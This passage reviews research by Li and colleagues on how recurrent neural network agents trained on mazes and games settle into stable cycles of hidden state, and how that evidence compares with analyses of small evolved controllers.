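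They treated the hidden state and the state of the environment as one dynamical system and tested whether its cycles attract nearby trajectories. To do this, they ran a second copy of the system from a slightly different state and recorded the distance $\delta$ between the two. Their stability measure averages the logarithmic change in this distance over $K=1{,}000$ steps:

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\ln\frac{\delta_{t+k+1}}{\delta_{t+k}}.$$

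The intermediate distances cancel, so $\lambda$ depends only on the first and last distances. A negative $\lambda$ means the two copies converge. At $\lambda=-0.01$, for example, the distance between them shrinks to about 0.005% of its initial value. The values were mostly negative for trained networks and positive for random ones.

A cycle and a resting state can both give a negative value, so the closed loops are needed to show that these are cycles. They also differ from a CTRNN's limit cycle under constant input. If a push moves a CTRNN forwards along its limit cycle, the rhythm stays early. The maze agent's cycle is a sequence of separate steps, and the sensory input at each position can bring the hidden state back to the right phase.

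### The role of repeated episodes

The repeated episodes help produce these cycles. An agent that takes the same route from the same start receives the same sequence of observations each time, so the network's input is periodic. Li and colleagues prove that such an input leads to a unique cycle within any region where the network always brings nearby states closer together. If each step multiplies the distance between nearby states by at most $a<1$, an episode of $T$ steps multiplies it by at most $a^T$.

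A network that does not bring all states closer together can have more than one cycle under the same periodic input, as the self-exciting neuron did when its input alternated quickly.

The evidence that the trained networks meet this condition is less complete than the proof. For one GRU agent, Li and colleagues calculated eigenvalues at 50 points along its cycle, leaving out the input, and found that all had negative real parts. This does not guarantee that every displacement shrinks at once. Under the matrix

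$$\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 10\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

both eigenvalues are $-1$, but a displacement in the second variable grows about 3.7-fold before it decays. Measuring the distance between two copies of the running system is a more direct test.

To test whether a periodic input was enough, Li and colleagues started a network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the observations from one successful route. Many runs settled into stable cycles, but most produced the wrong actions, which would have taken a freely moving agent off the route and changed its next observations. Only a few clusters of cycles produced the actions that would keep the same observations coming. The periodic input therefore makes cycles likely, but the trained network must also produce the actions that sustain them.

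### Comparison with the small-network analyses

Li and colleagues offer stronger evidence that their findings generalize than most studies of small controllers do. They found cycles with three kinds of network and two very different training methods, across mazes and eight games. Disturbed networks usually returned to a regular pattern quickly, but they could take much longer in *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where other moving objects keep changing the situation. Li and colleagues did not test tasks without repeated episodes, where cycles may not form.

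Their account also passes a demanding perturbation test. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of hidden variables that vary with features of the agent's route. They then gave an agent the values of these combinations from a successful cycle and randomized the rest of its hidden state. The agent settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. Randomizing only these combinations removed the advantage. This is good evidence that the combinations contain the information the agent needs to follow the route, though it does not show how the network calculates its next move.

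Li and colleagues' analysis derives far less from the network's weights than the best work on small networks does. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher could calculate how long each phase of a walking rhythm would last and how changing a weight would alter it. Li and colleagues found their cycles by recording trained agents. Their theorem explains why a cycle is stable once the observations repeat, but it does not predict from the weights which route the agent will take or which change would make it fail.

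The account also does not explain how an agent uses its first episodes to find a good route, which is the part of the behaviour that most needs memory. Li and colleagues leave this period of adaptation for later work. One approach would be to evolve much smaller networks on the same mazes and derive from their weights how exploration leads to one cycle rather than another. Researchers could then test whether that mechanism predicts how the large networks respond when a wall moves or an early observation is false.
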